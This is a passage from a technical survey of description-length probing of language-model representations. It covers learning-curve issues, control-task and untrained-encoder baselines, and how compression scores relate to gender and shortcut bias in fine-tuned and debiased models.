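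Estimating the surplus reliably can also take a lot of data. Whitney and colleagues prove a guarantee for an algorithm that trains probes on many independent datasets, with the loss capped at 1. Suppose a researcher wants to follow the curve up to 1,000 examples and have a 95 percent chance of an estimate within 100 of the true value. By the paper's formula, this requires about 530 separate datasets of 1,001 examples each, or more than half a million examples. In their experiments, Whitney and colleagues instead drew repeated samples from a single training set and measured the loss at 10 to 20 dataset sizes. This requires far less data, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

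Their estimates assume that the loss never rises when the probe gets more data. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested this kind of assumption on 72 classification datasets, with 25 repetitions at each training size. About 14 percent of the curves had statistically significant violations, where either the error rate rose with more data or the gains did not shrink steadily. The figure was 27.9 percent for multilayer perceptrons, small networks that many researchers use as probes, and 5.3 percent for logistic regression, which is a linear probe. Since the test allows up to 5 percent false alarms, the logistic regression curves give little cause for concern.

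These results concern error rates on tabular data, not losses on a language model's representations. Standardising the inputs removed most of the problem for the perceptrons, and Whitney and colleagues standardised their MNIST representations. Still, if a curve dips below ε and then rises above it again, the first crossing gives too low a sample complexity, and a sum that stops there misses part of the surplus. Measuring a few sizes beyond the first crossing would reveal such a rise.

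Whitney and colleagues accept that choosing a representation by its validation performance may be reasonable if only a fixed set of data will ever be available, and that mutual information may be the most appropriate measure if unlimited data is free. The same reasoning supports the compression score when the dataset is fixed and the researcher wants to measure how hard it is to learn from.

### Comparing at the same number of labels

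A simpler remedy is to keep the compression score and compare the datasets at the same number of labels, N. If one dataset has 3,000 labels and another has 128,000, the researcher draws random samples of 3,000 labels from the larger one, computes the score for each sample, and averages the description lengths.

Differences of this size are common. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, surveyed probing datasets and found sizes from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000. Even within Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatical annotations for many languages, the part-of-speech training data they list contain about 3,000 words for Marathi and 128,000 for Finnish. With the invented four-class curve from the first table and h = 0.2, these sizes would give scores of 5.1 and 9.7. A researcher could easily take this for a difference in how well a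 model represents the two languages, although the probe learns in the same way in both cases.

Sampling removes this difference, but small samples vary more, so the researcher needs several. A sample may also miss a rare class, which changes the class frequencies, unless the researcher draws a fixed share from each class, as Zhu and colleagues did. The datasets may still differ in K, class frequencies and how similar their examples are to one another. And if the loss-data curves cross, the ranking holds only for the chosen N.

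The common N also has to be large enough to show a difference between the representations. Zhu and colleagues tested this using the accuracy of a linear probe as the score, with four training examples for every test example. They compared BERT, a language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences, with GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, on telling past from present tense. A statistical test could not reliably detect the difference with 4,096 training examples, but detected it at least 80 percent of the time with 16,384. On a different task, detecting whether two words had been swapped, 1,024 training examples were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy they had damaged by further training on scrambled text.

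They also propose estimating the necessary size from a small pilot study, by putting half the observed difference in accuracy into a theoretical bound on the probe's error. The estimates are very cautious and vary widely with the size of the pilot. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, although 16,384 had been enough in practice. The corresponding bound for the online code is even looser, because the probes for the first few blocks train on so little data. Zhu and colleagues observed that these early blocks sometimes take more bits than the uniform code, especially when the classes are unbalanced in the first few labels. Small samples therefore make description lengths both larger and less certain.

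The block boundaries should match too, because different schedules give different scores even for the same labels. Blier and Ollivier fixed the number of labels in each block for images. Unlike percentages of the dataset, fixed numbers leave the earlier blocks unchanged when data is added, so the researcher can see exactly what the new labels contribute.

### Reporting the whole curve

Reporting the score at several dataset sizes is the most informative option, because results at a single N can't show a crossing. This takes no extra training with the online code, because the code for the first t labels is the beginning of the code for all N. The running total at each block boundary therefore gives the score for a dataset of that size. The scores for the invented dataset with 1,000 labels and four classes are as follows.

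| Labels sent so far | Uniform codelength | Description length so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 400 | 320 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 800 | 480 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 780 | 2.56 |

The score is still rising steeply at the end, so it would probably exceed 2.56 with more labels. The first block lowers the early scores because it makes up half of the data at 200 labels and a tenth at 1,000. Accurate scores for small datasets require smaller blocks at the start.

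Computing time is rarely an obstacle to making separate estimates at each size. Whitney and colleagues published a library that trains many probes at once on a single GPU, and measuring an MNIST curve once at 20 sizes takes about a minute.

Small samples are a poor guide when learning curves cross. Yan and colleagues tested a common shortcut, in which a researcher compares several learning methods on a small training set, drops the worst, and repeats the comparison with more data. The shortcut almost always found the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often for five whose curves often crossed. Yan and colleagues compared learning methods rather than representations, but a researcher who picks a layer from a small pilot study runs the same risk.

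The other reason is that the shape of the curve can separate cases that a single total could not. *Excess Description Length* (2026) examines whether fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. The paper divides its measure of learning by the number of examples. If the model already had the ability, this figure should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because a few examples are enough to show the model what to do. If the model has to learn the ability, the figure may rise at first.

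The paper explains the initial rise with a toy model in which the learner must see an example of each of many separate concepts. With 100 equally common concepts, it takes about 519 random examples on average to see them all, and a sample of 100 examples contains only about 63 of them. The loss on the missing concepts stays high until examples of them appear. Yan and colleagues also found that a perceptron's error rate on some real datasets dropped suddenly after a long stretch of little progress. If a probe learns a property this way, the score could stay near one over a range of small datasets and then climb quickly, and no formula fitted to the flat part would predict the climb.

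## Scores for random labels and untrained encoders

A uniform guesser scores exactly one on any dataset. Researchers also call two other baselines "random", and neither has a fixed score. One uses real representations with random labels, and the other uses real labels with representations from an untrained encoder, a network with random weights. Voita and Titov tested both with ELMo, and every score was well above one.

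### Random tags for real words

Voita and Titov took their random labels from Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word type one randomly drawn tag wherever it occurs. They trained the same probe, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on the real tags and the control tags of the Penn Treebank. They measured accuracy on a separate test set of 56,684 words.

| ELMo layer | Tags | Accuracy | Online codelength (kilobits) | Online score | Variational score |
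|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | real | 93.7% | 173 | 29.5 | 31.32 |
| 0 | control | 96.3% | 302 | 16.87 | 19.09 |
| 1 | real | 97.5% | 96 | 53.06 | 59.76 |
| 1 | control | 91.9% | 515 | 9.89 | 10.85 |
| 2 | real | 97.3% | 115 | 44.3 | 49.67 |
| 2 | control | 89.4% | 717 | 7.11 | 8.33 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones. Layer 0 ignores context, and a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so no probe can tag every occurrence correctly. In the control task, "love" always has the same tag, so a probe that has memorised it is always right. The control tags are easier to predict once learned but take more bits to learn. Voita and Titov call this a case where accuracy is wrong and codelength is right, but the two measures differ because only codelength includes the bits needed to learn the tags.

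Voita and Titov say the control codes are at least twice as long as the real ones, but with the online code they are only 1.75 times as long at layer 0. They are 5.4 times as long at layer 1 and 6.2 times at layer 2.

### Why random tags compress

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that the best way to solve a control task is with a lookup table. The table returns the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word did not occur there.

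With such a table, Alice pays for each word's tag only once. Suppose a text has 1,000 words, of which 100 are distinct, and each distinct word gets one of four equally likely tags. The first occurrence of each word costs 2 bits and the repeats cost nothing, so the tags take 200 bits instead of 2,000 and the score is 10. For a perfect memoriser that learns after every label, the score is

C = N / V,

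where V is the number of distinct words. New words become rarer as a text grows, so N/V rises and the score for random tags rises with it. A real probe does worse than the formula because it has to recognise each word from its vector. It also learns only between blocks, so a word that first appears early in a block can cost the full price several times before the block ends.

Unequal tag frequencies probably account for little of the compression. For English text with 16 broader tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimate the entropy of the tags at 3.61 bits, compared with 4 bits for a uniform code. A predictor that uses only the tag frequencies would therefore score about 1.11.

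The control score falls from 16.87 at layer 0 to 7.11 at layer 2 because the higher layers mix in context, which makes a word's identity harder to read. A low control score can therefore come from the representation as well as from a probe that memorises badly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. Their probe labelled 69.58 percent of control tags correctly with the trained model, but only 45.71 percent after they reset all of the model's weights to random values. If the control task measured only the probe, the accuracy would have stayed the same.

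Hewitt and Liang found the opposite. Their linear probe labelled 75.7 percent of control tags correctly with an untrained network and 71.2 percent with ELMo's layer 1. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang gave their untrained network ELMo's trained word vectors, which already distinguish words well, whereas Li and colleagues reset the word vectors too.

Because the control score depends on the representation, using it to adjust the real score can change which layer looks best. Layer 1 has the shortest code for real tags, but layer 2 has the highest ratio of real score to control score (6.2, compared with 5.4 for layer 1). With a linear probe, Hewitt and Liang's selectivity also favours layer 2, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0 for layer 1. They argue that a probe on layer 2 relies less on recognising words and must therefore use something else in the representation. Pimentel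 and colleagues object that memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalise it. The unadjusted score avoids this dispute because it counts bits used to memorise words the same as bits used to learn rules.

### Where the extra bits go

Voita and Titov split each codelength into the bits for the labels and the bits for the probe. Under both codes, the probe took several times more bits for control tags than for real ones. The variational code also prunes the probe, so the difference also shows in how many units remain. The weight counts below are calculated from the published sizes.

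| ELMo layer | Hidden units, real tags | Weights, real tags | Hidden units, control tags | Weights, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 and 49 | 17,000 | 214 and 137 | 127,000 |
| 1 | 55 and 35 | 40,000 | 272 and 260 | 307,000 |
| 2 | 75 and 41 | 61,000 | 308 and 481 | 421,000 |

At every layer, the probe keeps about seven times as many weights for the control task as for the real one. Real tags follow patterns that cover many words at once, but the probe has to store each control tag separately.

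### Other probe settings and seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the control tags than on the real tags. The other two had 50 units per layer and were probably too small to store enough tags. The code for the real tags was shorter with all ten probes.

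They conclude that codelength makes it unnecessary to search for a suitable probe. This holds for the real tags, whose online codelength at layer 0 stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits. It is less true of the control tags, whose codelength ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits as their scores fell from 19 to 11. A control score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the probe's size.

They also repeated the main experiment with five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 percent at layer 1 and 97.31 percent at layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 and 97.48 percent, which reverses the ranking. The layers' codelengths differed clearly with all five seeds.

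### Real labels with an untrained encoder

For the second baseline, Voita and Titov probed for the seven properties described earlier in the version of ELMo with random weights above layer 0. These weights form orthonormal matrices. A square orthonormal matrix only rotates or reflects a vector, so multiplying by it loses no information. The last column compares the bits that each version of layer 1 saves relative to layer 0, calculated from the published codelengths.

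| Property | Online score, layer 0 | Online score, untrained layer 1 | Online score, trained layer 1 | Untrained saving as a share of trained saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 24.5 | 38.5 | 58.8 | 62% |
| Phrase type | 7.7 | 8.2 | 15.6 | 12% |
| Grammatical link | 6.4 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 68% |
| Entity type | 13.1 | 15.1 | 19.8 | about 40% |
| Role relative to a verb | 9.3 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 9% |
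| Coreference | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 | none |
| Relation between nouns | 1.79 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 58% |

Even random layers add information about neighbouring words, which raises the part-of-speech score from 24.5 to 38.5. A second random layer adds almost nothing for any property, whereas the two trained layers usually differ.

Voita and Titov conclude that the untrained encoder gains less than half as much from context as the trained one. The scores at layer 1 support this, but differences between high scores correspond to few bits. The untrained encoder saves 62 percent as many bits as the trained one for part of speech and 68 percent as many for grammatical links. Training matters far more for phrase types and for roles relative to a verb, where the figures are only 12 and 9 percent.

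Coreference is an exception in two ways. Under the online code, the untrained layers score lower than layer 0, so random mixing made the labels slightly harder to predict. Under the variational code, layer 2 scores higher in the untrained encoder (3.74) than in the trained one (3.57), but under the online code it scores lower in the untrained encoder (3.1) than in the trained one (3.7).

A weakness in the variational probe may explain this result. On the trained layer 2, the variational probe reached 90.29 percent accuracy, while the standard probe reached 92.2 percent. On the untrained layer, both reached about 90.4 percent. The variational probe therefore seems to have missed information in the trained layer that the standard probe used. The two variational codes also differ by only 2.5 kilobits out of about 55, and the test with five seeds did not cover this experiment.

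### How much of the encoder is untrained

Voita and Titov's baseline is only partly untrained, because its word vectors come from the trained model. Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2 and got much lower accuracies.

| Property | ELMo, random weights above layer 0 | GPT-2, all weights random |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7% | 47.89% |
| Coreference | 90.7% | 78.33% |

The coreference figure for GPT-2 equals what a probe would get by always choosing the more common class. The two experiments used different probes and amounts of training, so the word vectors may not explain the whole difference. But they clearly matter, since a probe on ELMo's layer 0 alone reaches 91.3 percent accuracy on part of speech. In Pimentel and colleagues' estimates for English, a probe given only a word's identity removes 82 percent of the uncertainty about its tag, compared with 94 percent for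 a probe using BERT. Voita and Titov's comparison therefore measures what training added to the layers above the word vectors, while Li and colleagues' comparison covers the whole model.

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) argue that untrained encoders do well mainly because the test data repeats the training data. They count 97.11 percent of the Penn Treebank test words as ones a probe could label by memorising. That seems too high for the real tags, since ELMo's context-free vectors allow only 93.7 percent accuracy, and the count probably includes ambiguous words. When they removed the words that could be memorised, accuracy fell from about 97 to 84.31 percent with BERT, and from about 83 to 48.84 percent with an untrained BERT.

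Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that description length may be unnecessary on large datasets, because ordinary accuracy shows the difference once the test data is filtered. But filtering leaves only about 1,640 of the 56,684 test words, so the result mostly concerns words that were not in the probe's training data.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that, for simple models, the learning cost depends on the number of parameters and labels but not on the representations, so a difference in codelength should reflect only how well the probe fits. The sizes of the pruned probes partly support this. For part of speech at layer 1, the probe kept hidden layers of 50 and 228 units with the untrained encoder, compared with 42 and 172 with the trained one. But the argument does not explain the control task, where the same starting probe on the same representations kept seven times as many weights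 for one set of labels as for the other.

### Random labels for single examples

Other studies draw a new random label for every example, and these labels should not compress. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) probe Chronos, Amazon's time-series forecasting model. They feed it pure sine waves between 2 and 250 hertz and train probes to tell whether a wave belongs to the lower or upper part of a frequency band. They train probes for seven bands at each of the model's four decoder blocks and at its output layer. For the control task, they replace the true labels with uniformly random ones and expect a codelength "comparable to or exceeding the uniform reference".

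That expectation is compatible with Voita and Titov's control scores, despite appearances. When labels are uniform and independent of both the representation and the earlier labels, each of the K classes has probability 1/K, so any other prediction lengthens the code on average. With two classes, a probe that gives one of them a probability of 0.9 would need 1.74 bits per label on average, for a score of 0.58. Memorising old labels doesn't help because new labels don't depend on them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* reaches the same conclusion for the online code, which takes about N log₂ K bits if the probe's predictions stay close to uniform and can take more if the probe memorises.

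Pagani and colleagues report their results as the share of bits saved, 1 − 1/C. On the control task, this share was zero or negative, which corresponds to scores of one or less. On the real task, it was close to 1 at all four decoder blocks. It was lower at the output layer, especially for the low-frequency bands, where accuracy ranged from 86.05 to 99.52 percent across the seven tasks, with a mean of 95.67 percent.

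With independent labels and an online code, even a probe that memorises perfectly would score one or less on average. The control result therefore does not support the researchers' conclusion that their probes are selective, meaning that they do not simply memorise. The control is still useful because a score well above one would suggest that information about the labels had leaked into the probe before it encoded them. To test for memorising, the researchers could give each frequency one random label and use it for every wave of that frequency, as Hewitt and Liang did for words.

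Shuffling the real labels is a third method. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses it on a three-class task, and average accuracy falls to 0.332, almost exactly chance. But shuffling preserves class frequencies, so a probe can still compress the labels if some classes are more common than others.

How the labels are shuffled also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions succeed more often. The study uses this control to test whether a probe trained on the true labels can also tell successful from failed states at the same position.

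### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline suits a different question.

| Baseline | Score to expect | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guesser | exactly 1 | Does the probe save any bits? |
| Class-prior predictor | log₂ K / H(Y) | Does it save more than the class frequencies allow? |
| Uniform random label for each example | 1 or less on average | Has label information leaked into the probe? |
| One random label for each word type | usually above 1, higher with more repetition | How easily can the probe memorise words from this representation? |
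| Untrained encoder | depends on which weights are random | What did training add to the representation? |

The score of 53.06 for real tags is far above one, but its distance from one doesn't measure what ELMo learned in training. The untrained encoder is the closest baseline for that, and studies of gender information also use it. Comparing the two encoders' scores still doesn't show how the probe reaches them, because a probe may use word identity with one encoder and grammatical patterns with another.

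Hewitt and Liang combined the two baselines. With a linear probe, accuracy on real tags was 96.6 percent for ELMo's layer 2 and 96.3 percent for their untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 points for layer 2 and 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe could therefore memorise words more easily with the untrained network, even though the accuracies on real tags were similar. Voita and Titov used random tags only with trained representations. Measuring the codelength of random tags with the untrained encoder would show how much of that encoder's score of 38.5 could come from recognising words.

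## Compression as a measure of gender information in language models

A high compression score for gender does not by itself mean that a model treats women and men differently. Orgad and colleagues tested whether higher scores accompany more biased predictions. They trained language models in ways meant to reduce bias, then compared the models' compression scores with the bias in their predictions.

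### Debiasing and retraining

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 120 million parameters, to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, a collection of almost 400,000 short biographies. They used four versions of the training data. One was the original, and another was "scrubbed" of first names and gendered words such as "she" and "wife". The other two balanced the genders within each occupation, either by repeating biographies of the rarer gender (oversampling) or by dropping some of the more common one (subsampling). They trained ten models on each version and probed the vector that represents the whole biography.

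One of their bias measures compares the shares of women and men that the model labels correctly in each occupation, then adds up the differences across all 28 occupations. For the model without debiasing, the total is 2.39, an average of about 8.5 percentage points per occupation.

They then froze each fine-tuned model and trained a new classification layer for it on the original biographies. The bias should return if the old layer had only learned not to use gender, but should stay low if debiasing had removed gender from the representations.

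| Training data | Compression | Gap before retraining | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling was the best method at reducing bias in the model's predictions. But its compression score was not significantly different from that of the model without debiasing, and most of the bias returned with the new layer. The scrubbed models had the lowest compression score, and none of their bias returned on this measure. The gap ended up largest in the oversampled models, which also had the highest compression score.

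The four compression scores are in the same order as the gaps after retraining. The order also matches for gaps in precision, but not for gaps in false positives, where the subsampled models had the largest gap after retraining. The score predicted the level of bias after retraining better than it predicted the increase. The subsampled models' gap rose by 0.57 and the oversampled models' by 0.45, although the oversampled models had more than twice the score. To spot superficial debiasing, a researcher needs to see both a small gap in the predictions and a score that has hardly fallen.

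Another experiment shows why the score can't replace a direct measure of bias. Orgad and colleagues trained classification layers on top of the original RoBERTa without fine-tuning it, so the representations and their compression score of 10.12 were the same whatever the training data. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was 0.84 when the layers were trained on the original biographies and 0.16 when they were trained on subsampled ones. Compression measures the gender information that a classifier could use, but a classifier trained on balanced data can leave most of it unused.

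Scrubbing did not remove all the gender information. A probe still identified gender with 68.8 percent accuracy, compared with 90.7 percent without scrubbing, because ordinary words also indicated gender. Among nurses, for example, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men.

### How closely the score tracks measured bias

The second task was coreference resolution. Orgad and colleagues tested it on Winobias, a set of sentence pairs in which "he" or "she" refers to someone known only by profession. One sentence in each pair fits the stereotype for that profession and the other contradicts it. They measured how much the model relies on stereotypes by the difference in F1, a standard accuracy score, between the two kinds of sentence. To reduce this difference, they anonymised names in the training data, added copies of sentences with the genders swapped (counterfactual augmentation),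 or did both.

| Training data | Compression | F1 difference before retraining | F1 difference after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Augmented | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Both | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

They measured the relationship with R², the share of the variation in a bias measure that a linear fit on the compression scores accounts for.

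| Bias measure | Coreference, before | Coreference, after | Occupations, before | Occupations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-label gap, summed | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| False-positive gap, summed | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Precision gap, summed | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Correlation of the correct-label gap with the share of women | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

For occupations, most of the R² values are low before retraining because subsampling reduced the measured bias without reducing compression by much. They rise once the new classification layer restores the bias. The relationship for occupations was even weaker with DeBERTa, another language model, where no R² exceeded 0.37 even after retraining. Compression still did better than CEAT, an older measure based on how close men's and women's names lie to words about careers and families. CEAT's R² stayed below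 0.08 for occupations before retraining and below 0.36 for coreference.

The high coreference values are weaker evidence than they appear because the 40 models fall into two groups. Models trained with counterfactual augmentation have low compression scores and small F1 differences, while the rest have high scores and large differences. By a calculation from the published averages and spreads, whether a model was trained with augmentation would alone explain about 89 percent of the variation in the F1 difference, compared with the 82 percent explained by compression. Even if compression and the F1 difference were unrelated among models with the same training, the difference between the groups would produce an R² of about 0.8. Compression clearly reflects augmentation's effect on the representations, but these figures provide little evidence that it can identify the more biased of two models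 with the same training.

### Reading the baselines

Orgad and colleagues also probed RoBERTa before fine-tuning and an untrained encoder.

| Model | Compression, biographies | Compression, coreference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 5.61 | 0.83 |
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 10.12 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned, no debiasing | 4.12 | 1.98 |

On biographies, the untrained encoder scores higher than the fine-tuned model. Unequal classes can't explain this, because the probe uses the test set, where each occupation has as many women as men, so the class-prior predictor scores one. Even on the full collection, which is 53.7 percent male according to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), that predictor would score only 1.004.

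The size of the probe's dataset and the content of the biographies are a more likely explanation, though neither has been tested separately. The test set is a quarter of the collection, or nearly 100,000 biographies before balancing, so the extra bits needed while the probe is learning are spread over many labels. The biographies also contain names and pronouns, which leave traces in an untrained encoder's vectors that a linear probe can learn from enough examples. Fine-tuning then adapts the vectors to predicting occupations, and some of the gender information is lost. On this reading, the score of 4.12 doesn't mean that training put gender information into the model, since a probe can already extract more of it from a model with random weights.

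The coreference probe has a much harder task. It predicts the stereotypical gender of a profession from the vector of the profession word, with the pronouns masked. Because there are few professions, Orgad and colleagues sorted the data so that new ones keep appearing as the training set grows. Memorising "nurse" as female therefore doesn't help the probe classify an unfamiliar profession.

This design probably explains the scores below one. In an untrained encoder, nothing links one stereotypically female profession to another, so a probe that has fitted the early professions will make confident mistakes on later ones, and each of those labels takes more than one bit to encode. The paper doesn't give the number of coreference labels or their class split, but an uneven split would normally raise a score. The pretrained model's 0.96 is weak evidence that RoBERTa had no stereotypes before fine-tuning.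 It shows that this probe couldn't apply them to new professions well enough to compress the labels. Fine-tuning may have made the stereotypes easier for a probe to detect, because a model can use them to connect pronouns with professions.

### When debiasing raises the score

The year before, Mendelson and Belinkov had found that debiasing made bias easier to extract, though they studied shortcuts in datasets rather than social bias. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the usual training data, the second sentence often follows when all its words also occur in the first, and often contradicts the first when it contains a word like "nobody". A model that relies on such cues fails on examples designed so that the cues don't hold.

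Their debiasing methods change the training objective rather than the data. A weak model learns the shortcut, and the main model either puts less weight on examples the weak model gets right or learns what the weak model misses. They fine-tuned BERT with up to eight such methods, using five seeds for each, and used a linear probe to predict whether a sentence pair contained the cue. MNLI and SNLI are inference datasets, and FEVER is a fact-checking dataset.

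| Cue and dataset | Untrained | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, MNLI | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Word overlap, SNLI | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 to 5.8 |
| Negative words, SNLI | 1.47 | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41 to 5.24 |
| Negative words, MNLI | 1.48 | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60 to 2.85 |
| Negative words, FEVER | 1.37 | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00 to 3.31 |

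Nearly every debiased model has a higher compression score than the ordinary fine-tuned one. The main exceptions are two methods on SNLI's word overlap. Accuracy on examples where the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first rose from 38.9 percent to as much as 75.3 percent. The model that reached 75.3 percent had a compression score of 4.8, close to the highest.

Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, with correlations as high as 0.757. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.257. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would pass a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level. Better evidence comes from a single debiasing method whose strength Mendelson and Belinkov could adjust. The compression score for word overlap rose as they increased the method's strength. The effect was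 fairly specific to the cues, since debiased models scored about the same as ordinary fine-tuned ones on nine linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length.

In the two papers, higher compression goes with more biased predictions for gender and coreference, but with less biased predictions for word overlap. Orgad and colleagues note the disagreement, point out that the kinds of bias differ, and leave the reason to future work. They also changed the training data, while Mendelson and Belinkov changed the objective. A model that must correct for word overlap may need to detect it first, whereas scrubbing removes much of the gender information a model would detect. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the oversampling result, where gender became easier to extract and the predictions became slightly less biased.

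### A possible mix-up of units

Mendelson and Belinkov report suspiciously high scores for untrained encoders. They balanced every set of labels, so a uniform guesser and a class-prior predictor both score one. The untrained BERT scores 1.37 to 1.48, although its probe is right only 56 to 65 percent of the time.

A calibrated probe with accuracy a on two balanced classes needs at least 2(1 − a) bits per label. It reaches this minimum by being certain about some labels and giving both classes 50 percent on the others. Its compression score therefore can't exceed 1/(2(1 − a)), even if learning adds no bits. The table compares this limit with the published scores. It also includes the scrubbed biographies from Orgad and colleagues, who used Mendelson and Belinkov's probing code.

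| Labels and model | Probe accuracy | Highest score if calibrated | Published score | Published score divided by 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words, MNLI, untrained | 56.8% | 1.16 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Negative words, FEVER, untrained | 56.9% | 1.16 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| Negative words, SNLI, untrained | 59.8% | 1.24 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Gender, scrubbed biographies | 68.8% | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.18 |

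All four published scores are above the limit but fall below it when divided by 1.44. The code may therefore have mixed base-2 and natural logarithms, which would inflate the scores by that factor.

This is an inference from published figures, and only the code could confirm it. The accuracies come from separate test data, while the codelengths cover the training labels, which might have been easier to predict. Dividing by 1.44 also doesn't bring every score within the limit for its accuracy. On one linguistic test, detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, the debiased models average 51.6 percent accuracy and a score of 1.67. The corrected score is 1.16, still above the limit of 1.03 at that accuracy.

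If the units are mixed, the coreference scores fall to 0.58 for the untrained encoder, 0.67 for the pretrained one and 1.38 for the fine-tuned one. Counterfactual augmentation would then lower the score to 1.04, leaving the probe almost no saving. The fine-tuned model's score on biographies would be 2.86 instead of 4.12. Rankings and R² would stay the same.

### Gender and occupation in retrievers

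Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether compression predicts how well a retriever works and how fairly it treats queries about women and men. They trained 25 retrievers from 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random seeds, and excluded one that behaved abnormally. Retrieval training raised the compression score for gender by 9 to 47 percent and the score for occupation by 19 to 38 percent, and the gender score stayed higher throughout.

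The number of classes can't explain why gender scores higher, since having more classes favours the occupation score. If gender scores 30 and occupation scores 8, the gender score is 3.75 times as high, but an occupation label takes 18 times as many bits to encode as a gender label (0.60 against 0.033). The scores therefore understate how many fewer bits a probe needs to encode gender.

Uneven classes add a smaller distortion. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* reports that 30 percent of the people in Bias in Bios are professors, so a predictor that uses only class frequencies gets an occupation score of at least 1.14. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues repeated their gender probing on Wikipedia pages, where 85 percent of the labels are male and the same kind of predictor scores 1.64, so gender scores from the two collections are not directly comparable.

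Gender compression correlated significantly with retrieval performance on only four of 14 test datasets, and one of those correlations was negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then selected questions whose answers depend on gender, such as one asking for a country's first female prime minister. Compression correlated strongly with performance on these questions, but there was no correlation on questions about people that did not involve gender.

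Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also used iterative nullspace projection to remove the directions in the vectors that a linear classifier uses to predict gender. Performance fell by five points on the gendered questions and stayed the same on the others, so the retrievers had been using the information. But they still did better on questions about one gender than the other, by as much as before. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from the questions or the documents. They also reran the experiments of Orgad and colleagues with this removal method and got equivalent results, so the choice of method doesn't explain why the retrievers' bias persisted.

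After the removal, the gender score was 1.4, which they describe as nearly no information. If that score is correct, compression still saves 29 percent of the bits. But 1.4 is very close to 1.44, and if their code has the same suspected fault, the true score is about 0.97 and the removal worked better than they claim.

### Gender from layer to layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar computed the compression score at every layer of several language models, including two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, and compared each layer with the same layer of an untrained encoder. They used Bias in Bios again.

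In every model, the score fell through the early layers and reached its low point near the end of the network, where the untrained encoder scored notably higher than the trained one. The score then rose and was highest in the last layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the models first abstract away from gender and later rebuild it. But the information can't have disappeared in between, because the last layer receives only the output of the layers below it. It must have been harder for a probe to learn in the layers with low scores.

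Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased if its score exceeds the untrained encoder's by more than a threshold. By this definition, the model that Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned without debiasing would not count as biased, since it scored 4.12 against the untrained encoder's 5.61, even though its predictions were clearly biased. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned their own models to predict occupations. The scores dropped sharply, often below those of untrained encoders that had gone through the same fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that much of the remaining bias is in the classification layer, which is consistent with the retraining experiments.

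They also tested four ways of debiasing the pretrained models. The next table gives final-layer scores for the large version of BERT, along with results on two benchmarks of stereotyped or gendered predictions, where 100 is ideal.

| Version of BERT-large | Compression | StereoSet | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| Counterfactual data during pretraining | 11.98 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
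| Counterfactual data added afterwards | 20.34 | 69.14 | 84.56 |

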